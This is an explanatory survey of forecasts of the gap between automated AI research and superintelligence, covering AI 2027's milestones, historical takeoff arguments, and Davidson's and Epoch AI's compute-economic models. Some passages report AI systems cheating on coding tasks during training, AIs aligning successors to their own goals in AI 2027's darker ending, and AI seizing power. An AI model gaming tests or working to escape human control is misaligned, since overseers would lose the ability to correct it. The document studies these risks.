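# Forecasts of how many model generations separate automated AI research from superintelligence

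## What is being counted, and why does the number matter?

AI companies use their AI systems to help build the next ones. If those systems come to do AI research without people, progress could speed up a great deal. A small number of authors have tried to estimate how long it would then take to reach superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Some give the gap in months or years, while others count the generations of successor systems in between. Published estimates range from one or two systems in under a year to several decades. They differ partly because authors start counting at different points (when AI takes over the coding, or when it takes over all of the research) and stop at different points.

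Much of the vocabulary comes from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that published *AI 2027* in April 2025. In that scenario, a fictional company called OpenBrain goes from automated coding to superintelligence in under a year. Developers now treat the subject as near-term. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that he strongly expects the current pace of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems drive their own development. He named an automated AI researcher among the company's priorities.

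### The research loop

AI research is largely experimental. A researcher has an idea, perhaps a change to the network's architecture or a new way to filter its training data, then writes the code, tries it at small scale and uses the result to decide what to do next. Ideas that work go into a large training run, which produces the next model. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a supplement to the scenario, describes a typical month. The large run takes most of the project's computing power, or compute. Several teams share the rest. Each does about one small training run a week, and in between, individual researchers do even smaller runs to debug their code. While one team writes code or studies its results, another team's experiment uses the chips.

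Kokotajlo and Lifland divide AI research into two activities. Experiment implementation is writing, running and monitoring the code. Experiment selection is thinking up experiments, ranking them and interpreting the results. Forecasters call skill at selection "research taste". Kokotajlo and Lifland expect AI to take over implementation first, because there is plenty of code to train on and a computer can check whether a program passes its tests. Choices of research direction are much harder to grade.

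Automating coding speeds up research much less than it speeds up coding itself. In this scenario, coding gets about 100 times faster, but human scientists still set the direction and manage large teams of AI agents that carry it out. People also still have to wait for experiments to finish and discuss what to run next, and those steps come to take up most of the time. If coding took up half of a project's time (an invented figure), making it instantaneous would only double the pace. Kokotajlo and Lifland's best guess is a fivefold overall speedup, which they reach by adding together several effects of faster coding.

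Once research is fully automated, AI also handles selection, and the company no longer needs its human researchers. But the experiments and the large training run still take time on real chips. Much of the disagreement about the gap is over how much those two waits slow everything else down.

### Five milestones

Kokotajlo and Lifland defined four milestones in April 2025. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model*, a December 2025 revision, added the automated coder and reworded the rest.

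| Milestone | Skill | Speed, copies and compute |
|---|---|---|
| Automated coder (AC) | Can replace a leading AI company's whole coding staff | Runs on 5% of the company's compute |
| Superhuman coder (SC) | Matches the company's best coder on the coding tasks in AI research | 30 times as fast, with 30 times as many copies as the company has researchers, on 5% of its compute |
| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | Does all AI research at least as well as the best human researcher | April 2025: 30 times as fast and 30 times as many copies. December 2025: neither |
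| Superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) | Exceeds the best researcher by twice the distance from the median researcher to the best | Same conditions as the SAR |
| Superintelligence (ASI) | Exceeds the best humans by twice the distance from the median professional to the best, at virtually all cognitive tasks | December 2025: has a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare |

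AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) has a simpler test for the automated coder (AC), which is met when the company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. An AI could pass this test without working as fast or running as many copies as a superhuman coder, so AC is the easier milestone and should come earlier.

The definition of a SAR became less demanding between April and December. Under the December definition, a SAR must qualify as an automated coder and, using 1% of the company's compute, match the research taste of a staff made up entirely of people as good as the company's best researcher. AI would meet this definition sooner than the April one, so a forecast that counts from the December SAR will show a longer gap than one that counts from the April SAR, even if the two forecasters agree about everything else.

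The last two milestones use differences between people as a ruler. For the SIAR, the December definition works in standard deviations, where s is the distance above the median researcher:

s(SIAR) − s(best human) = 2 × [s(best human) − s(median human)]

If the best researcher stands three standard deviations above the median, a SIAR stands nine above it. On a bell curve, roughly one person in nine billion billion would be that good. No real population contains such a person, and the AI Futures Project suggests imagining a sample drawn from parallel Earths. Dates for SIAR and ASI therefore depend on extending a human scale far beyond anything observed, which is a reason to treat them as rough.

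The December model has another milestone between SIAR and ASI, called "top-human-expert-dominating AI" or TED-AI, which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The working test is whether the system could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States after three months' preparation. Some forecasts count only as far as TED-AI. The model tracks skill at AI research, and the AI Futures Project describes the model's translation of that skill into general ability as very rough.

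### Measuring the pace

AI systems improve because companies train them with more compute and because researchers find better software, meaning algorithms and data that get more out of the same chips. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains software progress in terms of the compute it saves. If a new method reaches the same capability with a fifth of the training compute, the efficiency gain is 5. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by that gain, so a company that doubles its training compute and adopts the method has ten times as much effective compute as before.

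The distinction matters because better software can quickly help produce still better software. A better algorithm can go into the next system almost at once, while a better chip design has to be manufactured first. Kokotajlo and Lifland therefore held training compute fixed and asked how far software progress alone would go. Forecasters call software progress that keeps accelerating without additional chips a software intelligence explosion. The December 2025 model also lets compute grow.

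Epoch AI's best guess is that software progress is now about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. The range is wide partly because developers often do not disclose how much compute they used, which leaves little data. A deeper problem is that the size of an efficiency gain may depend on the amount of training compute. In one experiment that Epoch AI cites, a modern Transformer, the network design behind current language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 operations of training compute and 26 times as efficient at 3×10^16. Some of the progress that seems to come from new ideas may therefore come from a few old ideas that help more at larger scale, and automated researchers might struggle to repeat that progress without more chips.

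Effective compute also depends on some test of when two models are equally capable. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) acknowledges this, and the group's website now by default shows the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks.

AI R&D uplift, which *AI 2027* called the "progress multiplier", measures how much AI speeds up software progress. An uplift of 5 means that a company makes as much progress in one week with AI help as it would have made in five weeks without it. The measure covers the whole process, including the wait for experiments. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated an uplift of 5 at the superhuman coder, 25 at the SAR, 250 at the SIAR and 2,000 at superintelligence.

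These are relative speeds, so a higher uplift makes research reach its limits sooner without changing what those limits are. *AI 2027* gives an example. Suppose the compute needed to train a model as good as GPT-4 halves every year under ordinary human research, and AI then raises the uplift to 100. The compute needed now halves every 3.65 days. But if human researchers would have run into diminishing returns and physical limits after 5 to 10 years, the accelerated research runs into them after 18 to 37 days.

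Coding uplift is the speedup of software engineers alone, and it is a poor proxy for the speedup of research as a whole. In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo estimated that coding uplift was about 2 at the time and would be about 20 at the automated coder. His evidence for the present value included an April 2026 survey of Anthropic's staff, which averaged 4, and a study by the evaluation group METR, which found 1.04 to 1.2 but which METR thinks is biased low. Estimates therefore differ by nearly a factor of four even though people can already try to measure coding uplift, and no such data supports estimates of uplift at the SIAR.

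### What counts as a generation

In everyday use, a generation is a newly named model, so OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra are different generations. But there is no fixed rule for when a model gets a new name. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's Agent-3 gets its new name because it incorporates two new methods, and no set amount of compute or capability separates it from Agent-2.

A generation can instead mean a new full training run. This is closer to an engineering fact, because a run has a cost and a duration, and because training is how software improvements get into a model. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reports that very fast takeoffs became less likely in the AI Futures Project's forecasts when it began to simulate the leading model's training run explicitly. (Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, whatever its speed.) But it can be unclear when a run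 ends. *AI 2027* calls "finishes training" a bit of a misnomer already for Agent-1, and in its scenario OpenBrain updates Agent-2's weights every day. Such a system could improve enormously without producing a new generation by this definition.

Forecasters who want a steadier unit can use a fixed jump in capability, such as the one from OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) to GPT-4 (2023). *AI 2027* puts their training compute at 3×10^23 and 2×10^25 operations, an increase in raw compute of about 70-fold. Software also improved, so the increase in effective compute was larger.

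How long a jump of a given size takes depends on how fast effective compute grows. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden assume that effective training compute has recently risen about tenfold a year, and at that rate a 70-fold rise takes about 22 months. Epoch AI's best guess is that software progress alone accounts for a tenfold rise each year, so with growth in training compute added, the same 70-fold rise would take noticeably less time. A company could also release three named models from one base training run without making a single jump as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, so a count of generations means little until its author says which unit it uses.

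### Chances to correct mistakes

The count matters mainly because of alignment, the work of getting an AI to pursue the goals its developers intend. Developers cannot program those goals directly, so they train a system, look for flaws in its behavior, change the training and check again. One full round is an alignment iteration, and a single model generation can contain several. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* describes such a loop for early human-level systems, in which developers audit the model with several independent methods, trace any warning sign to its likely cause, rewind the later stages of training and try again. Anthropic did a small version of this with Claude 3.7, when it found that partly trained versions cheated on coding tasks and reduced the cheating by adjusting the training.

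The case for many small steps is that developers learn something from each system about the next. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* treats the first human-level AI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, and holds that the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. OpenAI's earlier *Planning for AGI and beyond* gave the same reason for releasing weaker versions early, which was meant to minimize situations with only one chance to get things right. The argument depends on mistakes being survivable while the systems are still weak, and on neighbouring systems being similar enough for a fix to carry over. If ten modest steps separate automated research from superintelligence, each lesson has to hold only from one system to the next, whereas if there is one step, everything developers learned beforehand has to hold across the whole gap.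 OpenAI warns that insights from earlier models are not definitive for later ones.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that the number of generations cannot settle whether superintelligence will be safe. In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they divide AI systems into those that come before AI could kill everyone if it preferred to, and those that come after. Developers can safely test only the systems from before, but alignment has to hold in the ones that come after. They compare this to making a co-worker the mock dictator of a town to learn how he would behave as dictator of the country, when he knows that the townspeople can still stop him. In their view, tricking a weaker AI into believing it could seize power does not help much, because an AI that falls for the trick differs from one that has found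 a real opportunity. They also think later systems are likely to work differently inside from the ones researchers studied, so any lesson depends on an untested theory of how AI minds change as they grow more capable. If they are right, even a long run of well-behaved generations would not show how the first dangerous one will behave, and Yudkowsky's earlier essay *AGI Ruin* argues that failure on that first dangerous attempt is fatal.

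The two positions overlap. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, accepts that developers must get alignment right on the first critical try, but rejects the claim that they can learn nothing from earlier experiments and failures. The remaining dispute is over how much of what they learn from safe systems will still apply to dangerous ones. Smaller steps between model generations would make the last safe system more like the first dangerous one. This helps if the difference between them is a matter of degree, but helps less if what matters is whether the AI really has the option of taking over.

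It also matters who does the correcting. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an episode of the podcast AXRP, Lifland explains that in the scenario's darker ending the AIs have taken over the whole research process and align each new generation to their own goals. In that ending, more generations would not give people more chances to correct mistakes. In the other ending, the company slows down and changes its methods, but with a lead of only a few months, it has little time to check whether the new methods work.

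## How long did earlier thinkers expect the step from human-level AI to superintelligence to take?

For decades before language models existed, people argued about how long it would take to get from human-level AI to superintelligence. Most expected it to be quick, but few gave a number. Those who did mostly reasoned from trends in computing. Modern forecasts still use the simplest of their models, in which machines speed up the design of faster machines.

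### From "double the cost" to "soon after"

The basic argument comes from the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, which is close to the modern meaning of superintelligence. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better ones, and Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He had made a similar argument in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), where the explosion begins once a machine can design a better machine.

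Good did not say how long the step from human-level AI to superintelligence would take, but he did estimate its cost. He thought it fairly probable that if engineers could build a machine of ordinary human ability, they could build an ultraintelligent one for twice the cost. Taken literally, that puts superintelligence one bigger machine away from human level, but he offered no calculation and was not counting machines. He also thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. That forecast was wrong, but it concerned the arrival date, so the error is little evidence of how long the step takes.

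Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, was also sure that the gap would be short. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), he wrote that if people can build a machine equal to a human, there is little doubt that they can build a more intelligent one "shortly thereafter". He expected the first greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030, and a "Post-Human era" perhaps a month or two later, or even a day or two. He based this on an analogy with evolution. Humans solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does because they can try things out in their heads, and he expected superhuman minds to make a similar leap past humans. The analogy gives a reason to expect faster progress, but it doesn't show whether the step would take days or years.

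In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, the futurist Ray Kurzweil predicted human-level AI in 2029 and the singularity in 2045, a gap of 16 years. The singularity is an unusually distant end point, because he expected the machine intelligence created in 2045 to be a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence in 2005. On his exponential trends, AI would meet most definitions of superintelligence well before then, so 16 years is better read as an upper limit.

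In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers split the gap into two steps. He used "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. In his argument, each level comes "soon after" the one before unless something like a war or a decision to stop gets in the way. He defined "soon after" as within decades to be conservative, and wrote that "within years" would not be unreasonable. AI++ is a far higher bar than superintelligence as the AI Futures Project defines it.

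### Shrinking doublings

Eliezer Yudkowsky got a definite number in 1996 from a very simple model, which Chalmers quotes. Human researchers double the speed of computers every two years. Suppose AIs equal to those researchers take over the work, and run on the computers they are improving. Their first doubling takes two years. They now think twice as fast, so the next two years' worth of work takes them one calendar year, and the doubling after that takes six months:

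2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

An infinite number of doublings fits into four years. Chalmers points out that physical limits would stop the process before then, but perhaps only at speeds far beyond a human's.

The total is finite because Yudkowsky assumed that every doubling takes the same amount of work. Later doublings might be harder. If each one takes w times as much work as the one before, each interval is w/2 times as long as the last, and the sum becomes:

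total time = 4 / (2 − w) years, for w below 2

If each doubling of speed takes w times as much work as the one before, the total time is Yudkowsky's four years when w is 1, 8 years when w is 1.5, and 40 years when w is 1.9. When w is 2, the extra difficulty cancels the extra speed, so every doubling takes two years and growth is only exponential. Modern forecasters try to estimate the equivalent of w for AI software.

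The economist Robin Hanson (1996) immediately objected on a mailing list that computer power is not the same as smartness, and that Yudkowsky needed a more detailed argument for a doubling every two subjective years. The next day, Yudkowsky (1996) announced a web essay, "Staring Into The Singularity", that repeated his case.

Vinge had already illustrated the first objection with a dog's mind running at very high speed, which might live through a thousand years of dog life without reaching any human insight. Yudkowsky agreed that the model left out the quality of thought, but in a version quoted in *Singularity*, a later mailing-list critique, he calls the projection fairly pessimistic because it assumes that only speed improves. His reply answers Hanson only if the AIs do get better at thinking, which the series does not show.

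The second objection was more serious. Yudkowsky later argued, in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, that faster computers had done little to speed up chip design. He guessed that giving Intel's engineers computers from 1998 or from 2018 would change an 18-month doubling time by only about a month, because computing speed was not what held them back. Computing speed would matter more if the engineers were themselves programs running on the chips. Even then, the four-year total requires every other step, including building the factories, to speed up just as much. Yudkowsky eventually marked the 1996 essay obsolete, and he now writes that his kind of singularity "has little to do with Moore's Law".

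Ray Solomonoff, who worked on the mathematics of inductive inference, had published a fuller model eleven years before Yudkowsky's. *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985) starts from a machine with roughly one human's problem-solving ability in fields such as mathematics and science. He thought it would take about ten years to build ten thousand copies, enough to match the whole community of computer scientists. From there he used two equations:

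dc/dt = R x

d(ln x)/dt = A c, where A = (ln 2)/4 ≈ 0.173

Here c is the size of the research community, people and machines together, and it starts at 1. The computing power that a dollar buys is x, which also starts at 1. R is yearly spending, scaled so that R = 1 would buy one whole community's worth of machines in a year at the starting price. Spending adds machine researchers, and more researchers make computing cheaper faster. Solomonoff chose A so that a community of constant size would double the computing power per dollar every four years, roughly the trend he saw at the time. Together the equations give:

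dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

Once c is large, its growth depends on c², so each doubling takes about half as long as the one before, as in Yudkowsky's series. The community becomes infinite after 4.62 years if R is 1, after 11.11 years if R is 0.1 and after 21.51 years if R is 0.01. Raising R from 0.01 to 1 takes a hundred times as much money but shortens the wait by a factor of less than five.

Solomonoff used the middle case. He took the infinity as a sign that the equations break down, and claimed only that the community would grow at least a hundredfold within those 11 years. Most of that growth comes late, since in his equation the first doubling takes more than five years and the growth from 10 to 100 times the original size takes about one. Adding the ten years of copying brings his whole gap to about 21 years. He suspected that a single large machine would be far more productive than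 the same computing power split among separate scientists, which would shorten the gap. But he thought he might have underestimated the cost of the hardware by a factor of 3 to 10.

### Effort and difficulty

Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* has a more general formula, which a reading-group guide called *Superintelligence 6* sets out:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

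Optimization power is the effort going into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom was especially interested in the "crossover", the point after which the AI itself supplies most of the effort. If that effort then rises in proportion to the AI's intelligence, intelligence grows exponentially when recalcitrance is constant, but only linearly when recalcitrance also rises in proportion to intelligence, because the two increases cancel. Each doubling of intelligence takes less time than the last only if recalcitrance falls or effort rises faster than intelligence. Yudkowsky's series assumes falling recalcitrance, because each doubling adds twice as much speed as the last one for the same amount of work.

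Bostrom's book sorts takeoffs by duration. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. These takeoffs continue past the combined ability of all human civilization. His earlier paper, *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defined superintelligence as a lower level of ability, much as the AI Futures Project later did, so a takeoff that stops there should be shorter.

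The formula gives no dates without estimates of both quantities, and Bostrom's reasons for expecting low recalcitrance were qualitative. A human-level AI that reads very fast could learn a lot from the internet, and if it needed little hardware, its owners could buy much more. Or a single missing insight might hold AI back for years and then, once found, take it from below human level to far above. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* calls that last case grossly implausible, because human intelligence has many parts and AI research has progressed steadily. In the discussion attached to *Superintelligence 6*, one reader objected that developers would probably use up any easy source of improvement before reaching human level. That objection has held up well, since AI companies trained language models on much of the internet's text and spent heavily on chips long before those models could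 do research on their own.

### One machine or a whole economy

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated this question on a shared blog in 2008, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute later collected the exchange as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Both expected machine intelligence to arrive and to matter a great deal, but they disagreed about whether one project could race ahead of everyone else. Hanson's *When Is “Soon”?* describes the scenario Yudkowsky favored, nicknamed "foom", as one in which an apparently harmless machine in a basement grows powerful enough over a weekend to take over the world.

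Yudkowsky later argued in economic terms that an AI using its intelligence to improve itself gets a return in added intelligence, which it can reinvest. If the returns hold up, growth compounds within one system. His main evidence was human evolution. Human brains are only three or four times the size of chimpanzee brains, yet humans can do vastly more, so he saw no sign that returns fall off sharply around the human level. But human brains came from natural selection rather than from brains redesigning themselves, so the comparison is evidence about what better brains can do and only indirectly about how hard they are to invent.

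Hanson thought that useful improvements come from many places and that no single project was likely to outgrow all the others combined. He expected the whole economy to speed up together. In *When Is “Soon”?* he imagines the next 300 years bringing as much change as the last 100,000, with each generation of descendants arriving sooner after the one before. He argued that if neighboring generations have similar power, they can settle their conflicts much as human generations always have. He also told Chalmers that extrapolating past trends is enough to predict vastly greater mental capacity within centuries, without a special argument about an intelligence explosion.

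Hanson concluded that "soon" means little without a comparison. He would not mind a cancer that grew ten times faster than expected if the search for a cure went a hundred times faster. Likewise, a short gap between human-level AI and superintelligence is less dangerous if people's ways of checking AI systems speed up even more. Foom is so worrying because the AI in the basement speeds up while nothing outside does.

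In 2018, Paul Christiano proposed calling a takeoff slow if world output completes a doubling in four years before it first doubles in one year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, whereas at 3% a year output takes about 23 years to double. Christiano expected a slow takeoff because he thought that before anyone had extremely powerful AI, someone would have slightly weaker AI that was already transforming the economy. Yudkowsky doubts this, partly because regulation could keep the weaker AI out of much of the economy.

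A slow takeoff in this sense can still be over quickly. The test requires the four-year doubling to come before the one-year doubling, but it sets no minimum time between them. If output doubles in four years, then two, then one, and so on, the one-year doubling begins two years after the four-year doubling ends. All the doublings after the four-year one take four years in total, the same as in Yudkowsky's series. The test also measures output rather than ability. If an AI company automated its research near the end of the four-year doubling and reached superintelligence a few months later, the takeoff could still count as slow under Christiano's test.

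### Durations and counts

| Author | Start | End | Duration | Successor machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Machine of ordinary human ability | Machine far beyond any human | None given | No count |
| Solomonoff | Machine near one human's ability in some fields | 100 times the computer science community | About 21 years | No count of generations; 10,000 copies after ten years |
| Vinge | First greater-than-human intelligence | Post-human era | Days to months | No count |
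| Yudkowsky, 1996 | AI equal to human researchers | Infinite computing speed | 4 years | Infinitely many doublings |
| Kurzweil | Human-level AI (2029) | Singularity (2045) | 16 years | No count |
| Chalmers | AI at an average human's level | AI++ | Two steps, each within decades and perhaps years | 100, as an example |
| Bostrom, 2014 | Human level | Beyond all of civilization combined | Minutes to centuries, by type of takeoff | No count |
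| Yudkowsky, as Hanson describes him | Apparently harmless machine | Able to take over the world | A weekend | No count |
| Hanson | No fixed point | No fixed point | Gradual; 300 years in his example | No count |
| Christiano | Four-year doubling of output | One-year doubling of output | None given | No count |

Only Chalmers connects a number of successive AIs to superintelligence, and his number, 100, is not a forecast. His argument describes a chain in which each AI builds a significantly more intelligent one. He uses 100 links as an example to show that the chain need not go on forever, provided that 100 such gains are enough for superintelligence.

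Another of Chalmers's examples shows that the number of generations can be a poor guide to how long they take. He imagines that each machine needs two subjective years to build a successor that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent. If superintelligence means 100 times human intelligence, a multiple he also uses as an example, reaching it takes 49 generations and about four years. The first seven generations take almost all of that time, and the other 42 arrive within the last 12 days.

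The chain of successors could also stop short of superintelligence. Chalmers's argument depends on his "proportionality thesis" that a gain in intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. He concedes that returns might diminish, so that a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain in the next generation and 2.5% in the one after. If the gains keep halving, no successor will ever be more than about 21% more intelligent than the system that started the chain.

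## What do compute-based economic models say about the path from partial to full automation?

Chalmers's chain of successors stalls if each improvement makes the next one much harder to find. Economists have standard equations for how quickly research gets harder, and two models, published in 2023 and 2025, apply them to AI. Both trace AI's progress from doing part of the economy's work to being able to do all of it. They mostly cover the years before superintelligence is in reach, but the 2023 model's author also estimated how long the final step to superintelligence would take.

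### From 20% of tasks to all of them

In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), a report for the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), Tom Davidson estimated how long AI would take to go from being able to "readily" automate 20% of cognitive tasks to being able to readily automate all of them. A cognitive task is any part of a job that someone could do remotely or that a worker does with the brain, and Davidson weights each task by its economic value in 2020. AI can readily automate tasks if switching to it would be profitable, organizations could switch within a year if they made it a priority, and there is enough computing power to replace everyone who does the tasks.

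Automating 20% of cognitive tasks would be worth about $10 trillion a year. Davidson uses 20% as his starting point but calls the choice fairly arbitrary. He thought 5% was too low because one success, such as self-driving cars, could account for it, and 50% too high because AI might already be transforming the economy by then. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do roughly all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional.

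Davidson's model starts from how much computation would be enough to train AGI with 2020 algorithms. His median estimate is 10^36 operations, about fifty billion times what OpenAI used for GPT-4. He adapted it from an earlier report that drew on comparisons with the human brain and evolution. Later algorithms need less computation, so he measures progress in effective compute.

He then estimated how much less effective compute AI would need to do only 20% of the tasks. His best guess was 10,000 times less (four orders of magnitude), though he considered anything from one to eight orders of magnitude plausible. The evidence for this is thin. GPT-3's training run was about 300 times as big as GPT-2's, and Davidson guessed that two more improvements of that size might cover the gap, which suggests about five orders of magnitude. He also extrapolated from human brains, which suggests one or two.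 People with 10% bigger brains score about 5 IQ points higher, and he extended this "heroically" to a brain ten times as big. But this extrapolation treats intelligence as a single scale. AI is much better at some tasks than at others, so it could take over a fifth of the work long before it could do the rest.

### How automation feeds back into research

The largest training run grows in three ways:

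growth of effective compute = growth of software efficiency + growth of computing power per dollar + growth of spending on the run

Davidson assumes that investors "wake up" once AI can readily automate about 6% of tasks. After that, world spending on AI chips doubles about every three years, and the share of those chips in the largest training run triples each year until it reaches a cap. Spending on research also grows faster. Its effect follows a law of diminishing returns:

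S = k × R^r

Davidson's model treats software efficiency as proportional to all the research effort so far raised to the power r, which measures the returns to research. He estimated r at about 1.25 for software and about 5 for hardware. At 1.25, doubling the total research effort makes software about 2.4 times as efficient, and each doubling of efficiency takes 74% more research than the one before.

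The other central equation describes how tasks combine, both in research and in the wider economy:

output = (average of x^ρ over all tasks)^(1/ρ)

Here x is the labor that goes into a task, and ρ sets how well extra work on one task makes up for a shortage on another. Davidson's best guess is ρ = −0.5, which means it doesn't make up for it very well. If AI takes over a share f of the tasks and people move to the rest, output rises by a factor of at least 1/(1 − f), because people can concentrate on fewer tasks. With unlimited AI labor on the automated tasks, it rises by at most 1/(1 − f)^3. Automating half the tasks therefore multiplies output by 2 to 8, and automating three quarters multiplies it by 4 to 64.

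In the full model, some work also needs equipment or, in software research, computing power for experiments, so even unlimited AI labor has a limited effect. Researchers disagree about how tight that limit is. Up to that limit, bigger training runs let AI do more tasks, and the extra research and economic output allow still bigger runs.

### Crossing four orders of magnitude

In Davidson's simplest calculation, which leaves out automation, effective compute grows by half an order of magnitude (a little over threefold) a year, so a gap of four orders of magnitude takes eight years to cross.

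Now suppose that each tenfold increase lets AI do another 20% of the tasks, and that automation multiplies the growth rate by the minimum factor, 1/(1 − f). If d is the number of orders of magnitude already crossed, the share of tasks left to people is 0.8 − 0.2d, and the total time is:

∫ (0.8 − 0.2d) / 0.5 dd, from d = 0 to d = 4, which is 3.2 years

| Part of the gap | Tasks AI can do | Years at constant growth | Years with automation |
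|---|---|---|---|
| First tenfold | 20% to 40% | 2 | 1.4 |
| Second tenfold | 40% to 60% | 2 | 1.0 |
| Third tenfold | 60% to 80% | 2 | 0.6 |
| Fourth tenfold | 80% to 100% | 2 | 0.2 |
| Whole gap | 20% to 100% | 8 | 3.2 |

With the maximum factor instead, the crossing takes one year. If half of the growth comes from spending that automation doesn't speed up, the minimum factor gives a crossing of 4.2 years. Davidson's simulations also found that automation shortens the crossing by a factor of about 2.5, as in the table, but from a longer baseline. His full model has more bottlenecks, and with his best-guess inputs the crossing takes about 12 years without automation and about 5 with it.

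He then ran the model 10,000 times with randomly drawn inputs. The median crossing took 2.9 years, and 80% of the results fell between 0.8 and 12.5 years. The median is below 5 years partly because he threw out combinations of inputs that implied AI could already do much more than it did in 2023, and most of those had large gaps. His personal forecast, which allows for sudden jumps in ability and for delays in putting AI to use, has a median of 3 years, with a 10% chance of less than about 4 months and a 10% chance of more than 20 years.

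The training requirement affects the result more than any other input. When Davidson lowered the median requirement from about 10^36 to 10^31 operations, the median time to cross the gap fell to 1.7 years. For a given training requirement, a wider gap takes longer to cross but brings AGI sooner, because AI starts helping with research earlier.

Davidson also estimated how long AI would take to go from performing 20% to 100% of the cognitive tasks in software and hardware research. The median was 4.3 years, longer than for the whole economy because AI reaches 20% of research tasks earlier. He expected AI research to be somewhat easier to automate than the rest of the economy, and in some simulations AI was doing most AI research before it could do 20% of tasks elsewhere. A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) could therefore arrive well before AGI, and the gap from SAR to superintelligence would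 then include part of the economy-wide transition from 20% to 100%, as well as whatever follows it.

### After full automation

Davidson's best guess is that superintelligence follows AGI in less than a year unless people deliberately slow down. He defines superintelligence as AI that very significantly surpasses humans at roughly all cognitive tasks. Software efficiency was already doubling about once a year, and he expected companies to have enough copies of AGI to increase their research labor more than tenfold, so the first doubling after AGI might take a month or less.

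His estimate of r also makes it possible to apply Yudkowsky's 1996 series of shrinking doublings. Suppose the first doubling takes one month, each later one needs 1.74 times as much research as the last, and every doubling of efficiency doubles the research that AI does per month. All the doublings together then take:

1 / (1 − 1.74/2) ≈ 7.7 months

This fits Davidson's estimate but leaves out experiments and training time. He acknowledged that both could slow progress, that software might be much harder to improve by then, and that if AGI needed little training compute, it might arrive before there were enough chips to run many copies. He still expected superintelligence within a year. That forecast was not the main focus of his report, and it has no table of probabilities, unlike the crossing from 20% to 100%. He returned to the question in his 2025 work with Houlden on software-only progress.

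### GATE and the cost of going fast

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, puts a similar loop into a model of the world economy. Davidson chose how fast investment grows. GATE instead calculates the investment that would be best for the world's consumers over the long run, by dividing each year's output among consumption, ordinary capital, chips, and hardware and software research. With the default settings, world output is:

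Y = A × L^0.65 × K^0.35

K is ordinary capital, A is a constant, and L combines human and AI labor across tasks using the same kind of formula as Davidson's, with ρ = −0.65.

GATE adds a choice between two assumptions about workers whose tasks AI takes over. Either they all move to the remaining tasks at once, or they never move. Suppose AI can do half of all tasks and supplies unlimited labor for them, while capital stays fixed. Output can then rise about 3.1-fold if workers move, but only twofold if they don't. GATE leaves out retraining and job searches, which would put the result somewhere in between.

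With the default settings, doubling the world's stock of chips within a year costs ten times as much per unit of computing power as expanding it slowly, because factories and specialized equipment take years to build. About 30% of chips wear out or fail each year, so part of each year's investment only replaces them.

The law of research returns has the same shape as Davidson's, but the input is money:

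growth rate of S = θ × S^(−0.32) × I^0.14

I is yearly spending on software research and θ is a constant. Once software is ten times as efficient, the same spending produces about half as much growth, and doubling the spending raises growth by only about 10%. Software efficiency also has a ceiling, by default 10,000 times its 2025 level.

GATE's default requirement for full automation is about 10^36.5 operations, and automation begins to increase about six orders of magnitude below that. At Davidson's constant rate of half an order of magnitude a year, covering those six orders would take 12 years. AI Futures Project reports that GATE's median settings give AGI in 2034. Letting models run for longer can make up for about 2.5 orders of magnitude of training, so the largest training run has to grow by roughly 8.3 orders of magnitude from its 2025 size. Reaching that size by 2034 requires average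 growth of nearly 0.9 orders of magnitude a year, and at that rate the six orders between the start of the increase and full automation would take about seven years.

Most of the extra speed comes from enormous investment. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, found that the best level of AI investment for 2025 in the default simulation was $25 trillion, about fifty times the $500 billion planned for OpenAI's Stargate project. Simulated world output grows by more than 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks, and by more than 30% somewhere between 50% and 70%. They call the default simulation's 23% growth in 2027 far too aggressive to be plausible. When they added uncertainty among investors, weaker incentives for research and workers who never change tasks, growth was still 12% a year at 40% automation. Epoch AI presents the model's numbers as conditional on its assumptions,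 not as its own forecasts. If real investment stays far below the simulated level, the move from partial to full automation should take longer than GATE implies.

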